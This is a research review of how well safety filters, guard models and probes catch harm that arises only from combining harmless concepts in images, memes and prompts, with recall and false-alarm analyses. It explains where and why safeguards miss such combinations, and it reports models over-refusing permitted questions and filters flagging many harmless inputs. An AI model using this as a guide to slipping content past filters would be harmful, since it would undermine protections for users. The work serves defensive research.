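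The MDR values are less stable than the ranking. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an MDR of 40.9% in the earlier version and 58.5% in the later one, so the values depend a good deal on the details of the test.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture FLUX.1's attention connects with a given word. The maps picked out the right regions for ordinary objects, such as cotton or beer, but not for words that name the harm, whose regions should cover both objects together. The researchers conclude that FLUX.1 has no overall grasp of what the combination means. Attention maps are weak evidence about what a model represents, and these are selected examples, but the result is what one would expect if the generator only has to draw the two objects correctly.

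### What the filters caught

The image filters caught between 0% and 53% of the harmful pictures. A filter that reads only the prompt caught 83%, and an ensemble of filters caught 92%. The table shows recall, in percent, by filter and category from the earlier version of the paper, which uses slightly different categories.

| Filter | All pairs | Violence | Self-harm | Hate | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
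| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NSFW image detector | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| PerspectiveVision | 18.6 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 16.7 | 2.0 |
| MultiHeaded Safety Classifier | 21.7 | 48.5 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 15.6 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 41.1 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 28.4 | 9.7 |
| Q16 | 52.7 | 92.2 | 88.0 | 47.1 | 8.4 |
| NSFW prompt filter | 81.5 | 88.4 | 65.0 | 98.1 | 76.6 |

The first two filters detect only explicit content, so they were bound to miss a mosque with a pig, and their scores don't measure whether they can combine concepts.

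Q16 and LLaVA-Guard are more informative because their developers meant them to cover a wider range of harm. Both did well on violence and self-harm but badly on sexual innuendo. Many of the violence and self-harm pairs include a blade or a flame, which a filter could flag on its own. The sexual pairs include the banana with milk, where neither object looks suspicious. So the filters did best on the pairs that least required them to combine the two concepts. But they could also have failed on innuendo because they lacked the social knowledge to recognize it.

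Filters also miss kinds of harm that have little to do with combinations. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators on 669 prompts for images that are dangerous because of what they enable, such as diagrams, interfaces and records. The generators rarely refused, and existing detectors recognized such images poorly. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) turned news captions into prompts for sexual, violent and hateful pictures, and reports gaps in detection even for these. Low recall on TwoHamsters could therefore reflect a general weakness on anything outside a filter's training data. Showing that the combination is the cause would require a matched set of unfamiliar harms that are visible in a single object.

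Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the combination itself matters. They placed the pictures in CLIP's embedding space and found that a picture of a harmful pair usually lies between the pictures of its two concepts. The picture of the pair is also much closer to its own prompt than to phrases that name a category of harm. We would expect this if embeddings are roughly sums of their parts, as Uselis and colleagues found. A filter that compares the picture's embedding with a list of explicit phrases therefore has almost nothing to detect. The in-between position comes from a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances, but the comparison with the phrases doesn't depend on the map.

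The audit also does not test the best available filters. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) includes large general models in its tests, but those tests cover harm spread over several images.

### What the recall cost in false alarms

A recall of 83% sounds much better than 53%, but the two filters make very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose the test set has $P$ harmful and $N$ harmless items, and a filter has recall $r$ and precision $p$, where precision is the share of its flags that are right. It raises $rP/p$ flags in total, of which $rP(1-p)/p$ are wrong, so its false-alarm rate is

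$$\alpha=\frac{r(1-p)}{p}\cdot\frac{P}{N}.$$

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless pictures, and flags 530 of the harmful ones with a precision of 98%. It flags about 541 pictures in total, so 11 of them are harmless, and the false-alarm rate is 1.1%.

With the precision and class balance that Zhang and colleagues published, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% for the best image filter and about 35% for both the prompt filter and the ensemble.

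A filter that flagged 35% of everything at random would catch 35% of the harmful pairs. The prompt filter catches 48 percentage points more than that. The best image filter's catch rate is 52 points above its own false-alarm rate, so by this simple measure it is slightly the better detector of the two. The gap is 57 points for the ensemble, whose false-alarm rate is about the same as the prompt filter's. This suggests that the prompt filter produces most of the ensemble's false alarms and the other filters add some correct flags.

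The difference is larger in practice, because most requests are harmless. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the image filter would flag 530 of the harmful ones and 990 harmless ones, so about a third of its flags would be right. The prompt filter would flag 830 harmful requests and 34,650 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags would be right. No company could run a public service with a filter that flags 35% of harmless requests. Even the image filter, which flags 1% of them, has a rate about twenty times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for their production system.

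The rates could be higher still for innocent scenes with the same objects, if the test contains few of them.

The generator-classifier gap is roughly 46 points for FLUX.1, which realizes 99.4% of the pairs, while the best image filter flags 53% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the filter did equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, the gap for that model would be about minus 4 points, putting the filter slightly ahead of the generator. Neither figure measures the generators' compositional generalization, because nobody held these pairs out of their training data.

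### Training detectors on half of the pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the filters fail for lack of data by fine-tuning two detectors on half of the pairs. Both detectors then did much better, even on the other half.

| | Recall before training (%) | Known pairs after training (%) | Unseen pairs after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 21 | 91 | 68 |
| The other detector | 25 | 85 | 70 |

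Most of the original failure evidently came from training. If the detectors started out about equally weak on both halves, roughly two thirds of the first detector's improvement carried over to pairs it had never trained on (47 of 70 points), as did three quarters of the second's (45 of 60). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition models can't generalize to new harmful combinations at all. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues blamed missing data, not the design of the filters.

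But detection rates on known and unseen pairs still differ by 15 to 23 points, and the gap to FLUX.1 on unseen pairs is still about 30 points. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure of the defence. That is fair for a deployed filter, which would miss almost a third of new pairs. The result is much weaker evidence of a structural gap, because the detectors saw only about 25 pairs, a tiny fraction of what a commercial generator's data covers, and nobody tested a generator under the same restriction.

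The 68% and 70% may also overstate how good the detectors are, because the 51 pairs reuse concepts. A flame appears in four pairs and a child in four. A detector that had learned from some of the flame pairs to flag any flame would also catch the rest, and recall alone can't show whether a detector is doing this.

The small number of pairs also limits the precision of any claim about new pairs, and having thousands of pictures of each pair doesn't help much. Pairs vary a lot in difficulty, at least for generators. The average MDR was close to zero for a flame with Notre-Dame but much higher for a flame with a school. If recall varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 25 pairs would have a standard error of $30/\sqrt{25}=6$ points. On that assumption, the difference between 68% and 70% could easily be chance, and the 15-point difference between the second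 detector's known and unseen pairs is less certain than it looks.

Zhang and colleagues also show examples of harmful combinations of three and four concepts, but they measure only pairs. A detector trained on pairs covers these larger combinations even less.

### Storing the harm as a relation

A detector trained on pictures has to learn from them that the harm lies in the relation between concepts. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues instead specify the relation explicitly. Their system, TIDIER, checks a prompt against patterns of subject, relation and object, and against a list of slurs and coded words. They report its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

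With the word list alone, F1 was 0.91 on explicit hate and 0.41 on implicit hate, where the harm comes from a combination of concepts. Adding the patterns raised the implicit score to 0.79 and left the explicit one unchanged. The system then caught 82% of implicit hate, up from 43%, and altered 11% of harmless prompts. A small language model that rewrote prompts caught 71% of implicit hate but altered 82% of harmless prompts. The repair results are further evidence that the relation between concepts matters. When the system replaced only the subject of a hateful pattern, 76% of the harmful structures survived, compared with 8% when it replaced the whole pattern.

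A structured representation can express that two harmless things are harmful together, but the patterns help only with relations that someone has listed. When Kaippilly Mana and colleagues removed half of the system's entries, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.58 on implicit hate, but only from 0.91 to 0.88 on explicit hate. The implicit-hate score starts slightly higher here because the full system includes one further check.

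The researchers' procedure for proposing new entries recovered part of the loss, reaching 0.67. It reacted to 79% of prompts whose harmful concept they had withheld and to only 3% of safe ones. But it proposes an entry only when a separate harm classifier has given the prompt a high score. It therefore depends on that classifier to recognize harm in new combinations, an ability the audited filters lacked.

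### Removing a pair from the generator

If filters miss a harmful pair, a developer could try to make the generator unable to draw it. Concept erasure does this for single concepts, such as nudity, by training the generator further. Pairs are harder because the developer wants the generator to still draw each concept, such as milk, on its own.

Nie and colleagues designed a method for this, called COGFD. It starts from one combination, such as children with wine. One language-model agent proposes others with the same theme, such as boys with beer, and a second agent checks them. Further training then changes what the generator produces for these combinations, while keeping its behaviour on each separate concept close to the original.

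This worked fairly well in their own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They erased single combinations of an object and a painting style, then prompted the model for the same object in other styles. A classifier still recognized the object 93.7% of the time, compared with 98.8% before erasure. With five older methods, the rate was between 47.5% and 91.6%. *Erasing More Than Intended?* examines this kind of unintended damage across concepts related to the erased one in different ways.

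Zhang and colleagues tried seven erasure methods, including COGFD, on the larger generator SDXL, using the four pairs with the most prompts. The table gives the MDR in percent for the unedited model and three of the methods.

| | Banana and milk | Camera and bathing | Pig and mosque | Racial food stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unedited | 11.0 | 32.4 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| UCE | 66.3 | 31.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
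| KSCU | 35.7 | 48.7 | 35.3 | 24.2 |
| COGFD | 14.4 | 36.9 | 16.4 | 74.2 |

No method worked on all four pairs. UCE had a large effect on one and COGFD on another, and both had little effect on the rest. Utility usually fell where the MDR rose most. For instance, UCE lowered the utility score on the banana and milk pair from 95.4 to 89.5. Since the MDR also counts failed drawings as defended, some of its rise may reflect damage to the generator. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger generators are harder to edit in this way, which would explain why COGFD did better in its developers' tests, but four pairs are too few to establish that.

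Nie and colleagues also found that a combination is largely settled while the picture is still mostly noise. Changing the generator's behaviour in the first quarter of denoising lowered the CLIP score for the match between pictures and the erased combination from 33.1 to 22.4, while changing it in the last quarter lowered the score only to 31.0. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues, who check for hateful content during denoising, couldn't reliably separate harmful pictures from safe ones until about step 46 of 50. TIDIER therefore has to wait until the picture is almost complete, then go back to step 18 and draw the rest again. Their checker compares previews with reference pictures through CLIP, which was trained on finished images, so a checker trained on noisy ones might detect harmful pictures earlier.

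## Safety classifiers on harm spread over several inputs

In Zhang and colleagues' audit, each harmful pair of concepts appears in one picture. Harm can also come from a combination of separate inputs, such as the pictures in a post, a picture and its caption, or different parts of a text. A classifier that checks each input on its own can't detect this kind of harm, however accurate each check is. Researchers have tried several fixes, and the results help show whether the weakness comes from missing training data.

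### Several pictures in one post

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* covers sets of pictures that are harmless one by one. One set shows star-stamped tablets, a plastic bag, a digital scale and a bulk supply of coloured pieces, which together suggest drug dealing. The researchers made most of their unsafe sets in four steps:

1. Language models divided seven kinds of risk, such as self-harm, regulated goods and financial crime, into narrow topics and wrote harmful scenes for each topic.
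2. They split each scene into clues that are harmless alone, with one clue per picture.
3. Two image generators drew the pictures.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the sets, and their label counted only if all three agreed. Two people also reviewed each set.

This gave 1,434 unsafe sets, including some relabelled pictures from existing benchmarks. The researchers added an equal number of safe ones, trained a guard called MiShield on 2,294 of the combined sets and tested it on the other 574.

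| Model | Unsafe sets caught (%) | Safe sets passed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6 | 99.3 | 52.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4 | 96.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0 | 96.2 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 67.3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 93.7 | 84.7 |
| MiShield | 92.0 | 90.2 | 91.1 |

Three of these models helped to label the data, which may have inflated their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most unsafe sets but passed only two thirds of the safe ones. Its published precision suggests that it wrongly flagged about half of the remaining safe sets, and it apparently gave no usable verdict on the others.

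Commercial moderation services expect a single picture, so the researchers combined each set of pictures into one image for them. This format makes the task harder, cutting GPT-5.4's catch rate from 76% to 59% and MiShield's from 92% to 70%. OpenAI's service still did far worse than either in the same format.

MiShield was trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that caught only 45% of the unsafe sets of pictures. For each training set, a stronger model wrote three sentences that name the important objects, connect them across the pictures and draw a conclusion about safety. MiShield learned to write three sentences like these and then the label. Versions trained without one of the three sentences still scored between 88.0% and 90.4%, so the improvement didn't depend on any one of them.

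The researchers also reserved some risk categories, which they don't name, for a separate test. MiShield scored 86.7% on these, and its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 63.5% (although Qwen3-VL-8B's other published scores imply about 68%). MiShield's gain was about 19 to 23 points, similar to its 20.5-point gain in the main test.

False alarms probably became more common, however. The paper gives F1 scores for this test, 0.874 on unsafe sets and 0.859 on safe ones. If $F$ is the F1 score for one class and $e$ is the overall error rate, the share of all sets that belong to that class and get the right label is

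$$\frac{F\,e}{2(1-F)}.$$

The unsafe sets that the guard caught made up $0.874\times0.133/0.252$, or about 0.46, of all sets. If half of the sets were unsafe, as in the main test, the guard caught about 92% of the unsafe ones. The same calculation for the safe sets gives a false-alarm rate of about 19%, compared with 10% in the main test.

Some of the guard's false alarms came from connections that weren't there. It mistook a straw-lined crate with green cast objects for a hidden landmine, and a meat stall followed by anatomical models for a trade in human body parts. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake with tickets, cash and handwritten records from a harmless exchange between collectors, which MiShield judged correctly. MiShield also made the opposite error, taking the tablets and scale for sweets and their packaging.

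### Pictures with captions

A meme can be harmful even when its picture and caption are each harmless on their own. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuPHI, a test built to find out where models go wrong on such memes. It has 659 harmful memes and 971 harmless ones, many of which share a picture, so the picture alone can't reveal the label. For example, a picture of someone eating with chopsticks appears once with the caption "strange food tastes", which mocks East Asian food, and once with "lunch break". The test excludes memes that require knowledge of old television shows or other niche references.

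Six open models and GPT-5.5 classified the memes as harmful or harmless. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and guessing gives about 50. The open models scored between 46 and 67, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.

The open models' main problem was false alarms. On the 96 test memes, they caught at least 87% of the harmful ones but passed fewer than half of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 caught 73% of the harmful memes and passed 90% of the harmless ones. When the models were prompted to describe the picture and the text separately before judging, the open models' average rose by 17.5 points, but GPT-5.5's catch rate fell to 65%.

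Saha and colleagues then compared the open models' explanations with explanations that people had checked. The models adequately described the picture and the words at least 87% of the time, but successfully explained why the combination was harmful only 52% to 76% of the time. In one case, a model correctly described banknotes coming out of a machine and explained the caption "look like a million bucks", but called the meme harmless. Saha and colleagues count it as harmful because it suggests counterfeiting. That label is debatable, but the overall results suggest that these models have more trouble connecting or judging the parts than identifying them.

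Training on labels raised scores on memes from the same collection but transferred poorly to others. After training on MuPHI, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 91.6 on it but averaged 59.6 on three other collections: Facebook's Hateful Memes and two sets about COVID-19 and politics. Two older methods designed for memes averaged 42 and 38. These collections require different background knowledge and define harm differently, so poor transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to combine picture and text.

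### Rewarding the reasoning

Saha and colleagues tried to improve transfer by rewarding good reasoning as well as correct labels. Their method, CHIL, first trains a model on labels. The model then writes eight analyses of each meme, and further training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is

$$R=R_{\text{out}}+0.4\,c\,R_{\text{res}}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and $-1$ for a wrong one. $R_{\text{res}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures whether the analysis connects a specific part of the picture to specific words, whether it keeps to the evidence it has described, and whether the verdict follows. The factor $c$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0.25 if it isn't. A wrong verdict always scores lower than a correct one, however good the reasoning. For example, an analysis with grades of 2, 3 and 2 out of 3 on these criteria has $R_{\text{res}}=7/9$, so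 it scores about 1.31 with a correct verdict and $-0.92$ with a wrong one.

The grader is a small language model that receives the analysis and the caption but not the picture. It can therefore check whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the description of the picture is true.

With training on MuPHI, the COVID-19 memes or the political memes, CHIL beat label training in all 27 transfer tests, by an average of 2.5 points. With training on Facebook's memes, it beat label training by 8.9 points on that collection but did worse in seven of nine transfer tests. Saha and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels in Facebook's collection caused the poorer transfer.

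The improvement is consistent but small. In one experiment, the average macro-F1 of a model trained on MuPHI rose from 58.7 to 62.0 on the COVID-19 and political memes, while the model scored 96.9 on MuPHI itself. Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms, so the gain doesn't show which kind of error became rarer.

### Safe inputs with an unsafe joint meaning

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark in which a harmless picture accompanies a harmless request. One case pairs a view down from a rooftop with a request to encourage exploring new worlds. Together they may suggest that the user is considering suicide. The benchmark has 167 cases written by people and 102 written with the help of a language model.

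The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V gave safe responses to 53% of the handwritten cases, and 13 of the 15 models scored below 50%. GPT-4o's responses were safe in 51% of cases and both safe and useful in 47%.

More recently, Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested 14 small open models on SIUO's handwritten cases combined with another benchmark, MOSSBench, which supplied all the safe cases. They report AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.79, with a median of about 0.61.

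When Barrios and Barrios removed the pictures, the median score rose to 0.71. The wording of the requests evidently helps separate safe cases from unsafe ones in the combined set, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the models understand the joint meaning of picture and request. Thirteen of the 14 models also rated SIUO's unsafe cases as safer than MOSSBench's unsafe cases.

Barrios and Barrios report results for the strongest current models on a related benchmark, MSSBench. Each item pairs one request with two photographs, one of a safe scene and one of a dangerous scene. The unsafe photographs are usually larger because they come from the web, while the safe ones come from a standard research collection. A rule that labels a picture unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Barrios and Barrios therefore made a corrected set of 88 pairs in which the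 sizes match. The table gives percentages for the size rule and four of the seven commercial models they tested.

| Classifier | Safe scenes passed | Dangerous scenes flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3 | 82.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 61.2 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8 | 63.5 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
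| Image size alone | 93.0 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

Some current models therefore still miss more than a third of these dangerous scenes, though the best one does well on both kinds. The size rule is also a reason for caution about MiShield's results. MiShield's developers say only that they collected the safe sets and annotators checked them. If more of the safe sets than of the unsafe ones contained real photographs, the guard could have learned partly to recognize generated pictures.

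### Recognizing a danger and acting on it

The language model in *Prefix Probing* sometimes gave harmful answers to requests it had judged risky. Models given pictures can show a similar gap between judging a risk and responding to it. In an example from Barrios and Barrios, a user asks which camera settings are best for photographing moving trains, and includes either a photograph of a rail yard from above or one taken on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the rail yard and 26.9% for the track. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe, because both probabilities were below 50%. Another small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, labelled both correctly. When asked the question without any instruction about safety, both models gave camera settings and neither mentioned the track.

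Ranking two scenes is easier than labelling each one, so some difference between the two scores is normal. Barrios and Barrios split it into three parts. Let $R$ be the share of pairs in which the dangerous scene gets the higher score, $A$ the accuracy of the labels, and $A^*$ the accuracy at the best possible threshold. Then

$$R-A=(A^*-A)+(\text{AUROC}-A^*)+(R-\text{AUROC}).$$

For Qwen3.5-2B on MSSBench, $R$ is 88.0% and $A$ is 69.8%, a difference of about 18 points. About nine points come from a badly placed threshold. Another seven come from overlap between the scores of safe and dangerous scenes, which no threshold can fully separate. The remaining two come from pairs that the model ranks correctly even though its scores aren't comparable between situations.

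A better threshold would therefore remove about half of this difference without any improvement in recognition. But a threshold low enough to catch most dangers can also flag many safe cases. Barrios and Barrios averaged the scores of two small models and used labelled examples to set a threshold that missed about 10% of unsafe cases. That threshold wrongly flagged 35% of safe cases on MSSBench and 78% on MOSSBench and SIUO combined.

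Another way to set the threshold uses the average score of a batch of cases instead of labels. This worked well when about half of the cases were unsafe, but less well when unsafe cases were rare, as they are in most real traffic. Comparing pictures for the same request worked better. On a benchmark with six pictures per request, this raised average accuracy by 6.8 points over the same method with pictures from unrelated requests. But this comparison requires both safe and dangerous pictures for the same request, which a filter usually doesn't have.

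The difference between ranking and warning was even larger. On 150 pairs, both small models ranked the dangerous scene above the safe one at least 92% of the time. Yet Qwen3.5-2B's ordinary answers included a warning for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B's included one for about a quarter of each. Only the ranking prompt asked about safety, which may explain part of the difference. An assistant's failure to warn therefore doesn't prove that a classifier built from the same model would miss the danger.

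A higher risk score doesn't prove recognition either, because the model may be responding to something else in the scene. All the models in this analysis were also small, with fewer than ten billion parameters. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger language models, which generally refuse a harmful aim when a user states it but often comply when they have to infer it.

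### Probes that learned phrasing

A probe on a language model's internal states can fail even when the model itself could give the right answer. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were almost always right on new requests from the collections used in training, but they missed most of the harmful requests in other collections. For example, one probe of Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.5% of the time on requests from familiar collections but caught only 29% and 42% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar ones.

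To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words but keep the sentence pattern, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, their accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar material, which also suggests that the probes relied on surface features of the text.

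The probes also reacted to single words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The rest of the question makes the alarming word harmless, which is the reverse of interaction harm. A probe that responds mainly to "kill" will flag these questions and miss harm that involves no alarming word.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether ordinary requests were harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models can judge harmfulness but the probes don't use that ability. They didn't ask the models directly about the rewritten requests, so the results don't show that the models would have judged those correctly.

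The results apply to probes trained on a few hundred examples from one or two sources, and probes trained on more varied examples might do much better.

### How far a learned refusal spreads

Studies of refusal on dangerous topics can't easily separate the effect of a new method from that of a model's earlier safety training. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) avoided this problem in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* by using harmless concepts. Their benchmark, SELECT, might require a model to refuse all questions about rivers, including the Nile, but not questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. They tested five methods, including prompt instructions, changes to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning.

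Most methods made models refuse more than 80% of questions about the chosen concept. The refusal rate was 19 percentage points lower on average for narrower concepts, such as particular rivers. The drop was 7 points for fine-tuning on examples of refusal, compared with 21 to 26 points for prompting and changes to activations.

SELECT also has 156 combinations of concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks. A model that refuses questions about bodies of water in England should also refuse questions about rivers in London, but still answer questions about England or about bodies of water in Africa. Refusal of the chosen combinations was only 3.4 points lower than refusal of single concepts, and it extended to narrower combinations somewhat more often.

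But the models also refused many more questions that they should have answered. After fine-tuning on examples, they answered about 69% of related but permitted questions for single concepts and 48% for combinations. Fine-tuning generalized best to narrower single concepts but was therefore the least selective method on combinations. Changing the activations gave the best balance between refusing and answering on combinations.

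This is the text equivalent of flagging every syringe after learning that a syringe with white powder is harmful. SELECT measures only whether a model refuses, so it can't show whether the model failed to tell the combinations apart or told them apart and refused anyway. It also trains refusal of each combination directly and doesn't test whether a model can infer that a new combination is forbidden.

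### What the repairs suggest about the cause

MiShield's training set was small, but training on it roughly doubled the starting model's catch rate and improved accuracy about as much on categories held out of training as on those included. For these picture sets, missing training data seems to be the main cause of the original failure, since recognition models with a basic inability to connect harmless parts should not have improved this way. The result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which most of the improvement from training on some harmful pairs carried over to others.

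Training on one meme collection helped much less on the others, but this was a harder test. The meme collections differ in topic, source and labelling, whereas MiShield's reserved categories probably shared a construction process and a visual style with its training data, and may have shared many objects too. Together, the results suggest that training teaches models to connect familiar kinds of material, and that this ability transfers less well when the material and the definition of harm change.

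More data doesn't necessarily solve that problem. When Saha and colleagues added Facebook's memes to MuPHI in training, the average score on the COVID-19 and political memes was 63.0, compared with 63.2 after training five times as long on MuPHI alone. The quality of the labels may matter more than the number of datasets.

A stronger test of the data explanation would hold out particular combinations within one collection. These repairs can't show whether a structural gap remains, because nobody trained a generator on the same material. The same is true of the detectors trained on half of Zhang and colleagues' pairs.

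False alarms are the larger obstacle to practical use. If one in 100 picture sets were harmful, the rate assumed earlier for the image filters, only about 9% of the sets MiShield flagged would be harmful. At the false-alarm rate estimated for the reserved categories, only about 5% would be. That precision might be acceptable for choosing which posts a stronger classifier should check, but not for blocking posts automatically.

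## How the gap changes with data, model size and cost

Developers can scale a model by training it on more data, making it larger, or letting it compute more for each decision. Each can help a generator and its classifier by different amounts, and the two rarely have similar budgets. The best evidence is about data, where a study of classifiers and a study of generators reached much the same result.

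### More pictures or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. If each property has $n$ values, there are $n^2$ combinations. They let each value appear in only $k$ combinations during training, then tested the networks on the combinations they had left out.

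With three digits and three colours, each seen in two combinations during training, the network was almost perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on digits was about 78 points lower on unseen ones. This made it less accurate than guessing, probably because each colour in the test was paired with the one digit it had never appeared with in training, so the colour was evidence against the correct answer.

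Training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 points on new combinations. This test used only one combination per value, so each digit always had the same colour in training. A network could therefore identify both the digit and the colour from colour alone, and more such pictures would not correct this. A fairer test used photographs of objects and two combinations per value, and more pictures made no difference there either.

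Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. On most of the data sets, that accuracy passed 90% once training covered more than 75% of the possible combinations.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on generators. They trained small diffusion models to draw one of four shapes in one of eight colours, and a program checked the drawings. They kept the total number of training images fixed, so training on more combinations meant fewer images of each.

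| Task | Training images | Combinations in training | Success on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a digit and its colour | 60,000 | 40 of 100 | 66.0% |
| Name a digit and its colour | 60,000 | 80 of 100 | 95.1% |
| Draw a shape in a colour | about 15,000 | 8 of 32 | 38.4% |
| Draw a shape in a colour | about 15,000 | 16 of 32 | 89.6% |
| Draw a shape in a colour | about 15,000 | 24 of 32 | 100% |

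The table can't show whether naming or drawing generalizes better, because the two tasks used different material and were scored differently. A drawing counted as correct only if both its shape and its colour were right, while the naming figures average the accuracy for shape and for colour. A naming network that averages 66% could get both right as rarely as 32% of the time. The drawing results also varied a lot between training runs, especially with only eight combinations.

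When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with the number of objects, accuracy on held-out combinations stayed poor even at 75% coverage, mostly because the model drew objects that touched and merged.

The number of partners each concept has in training seems to matter more than the share of all combinations covered. Models may therefore not always need 75% of the combinations, which no data set can cover when the vocabulary is large. In the drawing experiments, success was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. With eight shapes and 16 colours, one model succeeded on every held-out combination after training on a quarter of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues likewise found that adding values to each property helped even when the number of combinations per value stayed the same.

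Pairing each of 1,000 concepts with six others would take only 3,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs. Real concepts vary far more than coloured shapes, so six partners would surely be too few, but the number needed may still be manageable.

### How coverage alone could produce a gap

Suppose a generator and a classifier both improved with coverage exactly as the drawing models did. If the generator's training covered 75% of the combinations and the classifier's covered 25%, the gap would be about 62 points, even though neither task is harder than the other.

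In practice, commercial image generators learn from huge collections of web pictures, while Zhang and colleagues trained their detectors on about 25 harmful pairs, and the MultiHeaded Safety Classifier was trained on 800 pictures. Web data is still far from complete. Uselis and colleagues found that phrases such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur in LAION-400M, a large public collection of pictures and captions. The generator has an advantage because most concepts in its training data appear with many others, though not with all of them.

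A filter can get some of this variety by starting from a pretrained encoder, which also helped in Brady and colleagues' experiments. It still benefits from variety in its own training. When Uselis and colleagues trained a small network on the embeddings of a large DINO model, its accuracy on unseen combinations of unusual shapes and colours rose from 70% to 95% as coverage rose from 25% to 93%.

New pairs also give a safety classifier information about which combinations are harmful. If its training data has no pictures of a pig with a mosque, the classifier lacks an example of that combination and possibly also the information that it is offensive. More pictures of a syringe with white powder would supply neither. A developer with a budget for 10,000 labels should therefore probably spread them over many pairs. It is unclear how few images per pair would be enough, because the experiments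 with shapes and colours never used fewer than about 150 per combination.

Limited evidence from text classifiers suggests that adding more examples soon stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in Anthropic's classifier system on about a quarter of their data and found that using more didn't improve it. They didn't test whether a wider range of topics would improve it.

### Larger generators and larger guard models

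Evidence on model size is much weaker. Sethi and colleagues enlarged their generator from 22 million to about 306 million parameters and tested it on single properties outside the training range. Average accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for the number of objects and from 30% to 43% for position, but fell slightly for size and rotation. For some of these properties, accuracy varied widely between runs, and none of the tests involved new combinations of familiar values. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, newer generators usually realized harmful pairs more often, but they differed in data and design as well as size.

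Larger guard models don't reliably do better on ordinary safety tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the smaller version scored higher in two families. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with two billion parameters and 54.7% with nine billion, and Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with one billion and 48.4% with eight billion. The larger versions may flag less at their default thresholds. Comparing both sizes at the same false-alarm rate would test this.

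The same evaluation included 145 prompts that were not from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the ten models, but its accuracy fell by 57 points on these prompts, while that of a Granite guard with five billion parameters fell by six. Rankings based on public benchmarks may therefore be poor predictors of how well models handle new combinations.

Other comparisons suggest that training matters more than size, at least for a plain verdict. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that came within 1.4 points of the best model tested, while the 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma did worse than several smaller guards. But *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) found that larger models were reliably better overall, although a 3-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion one in one category.

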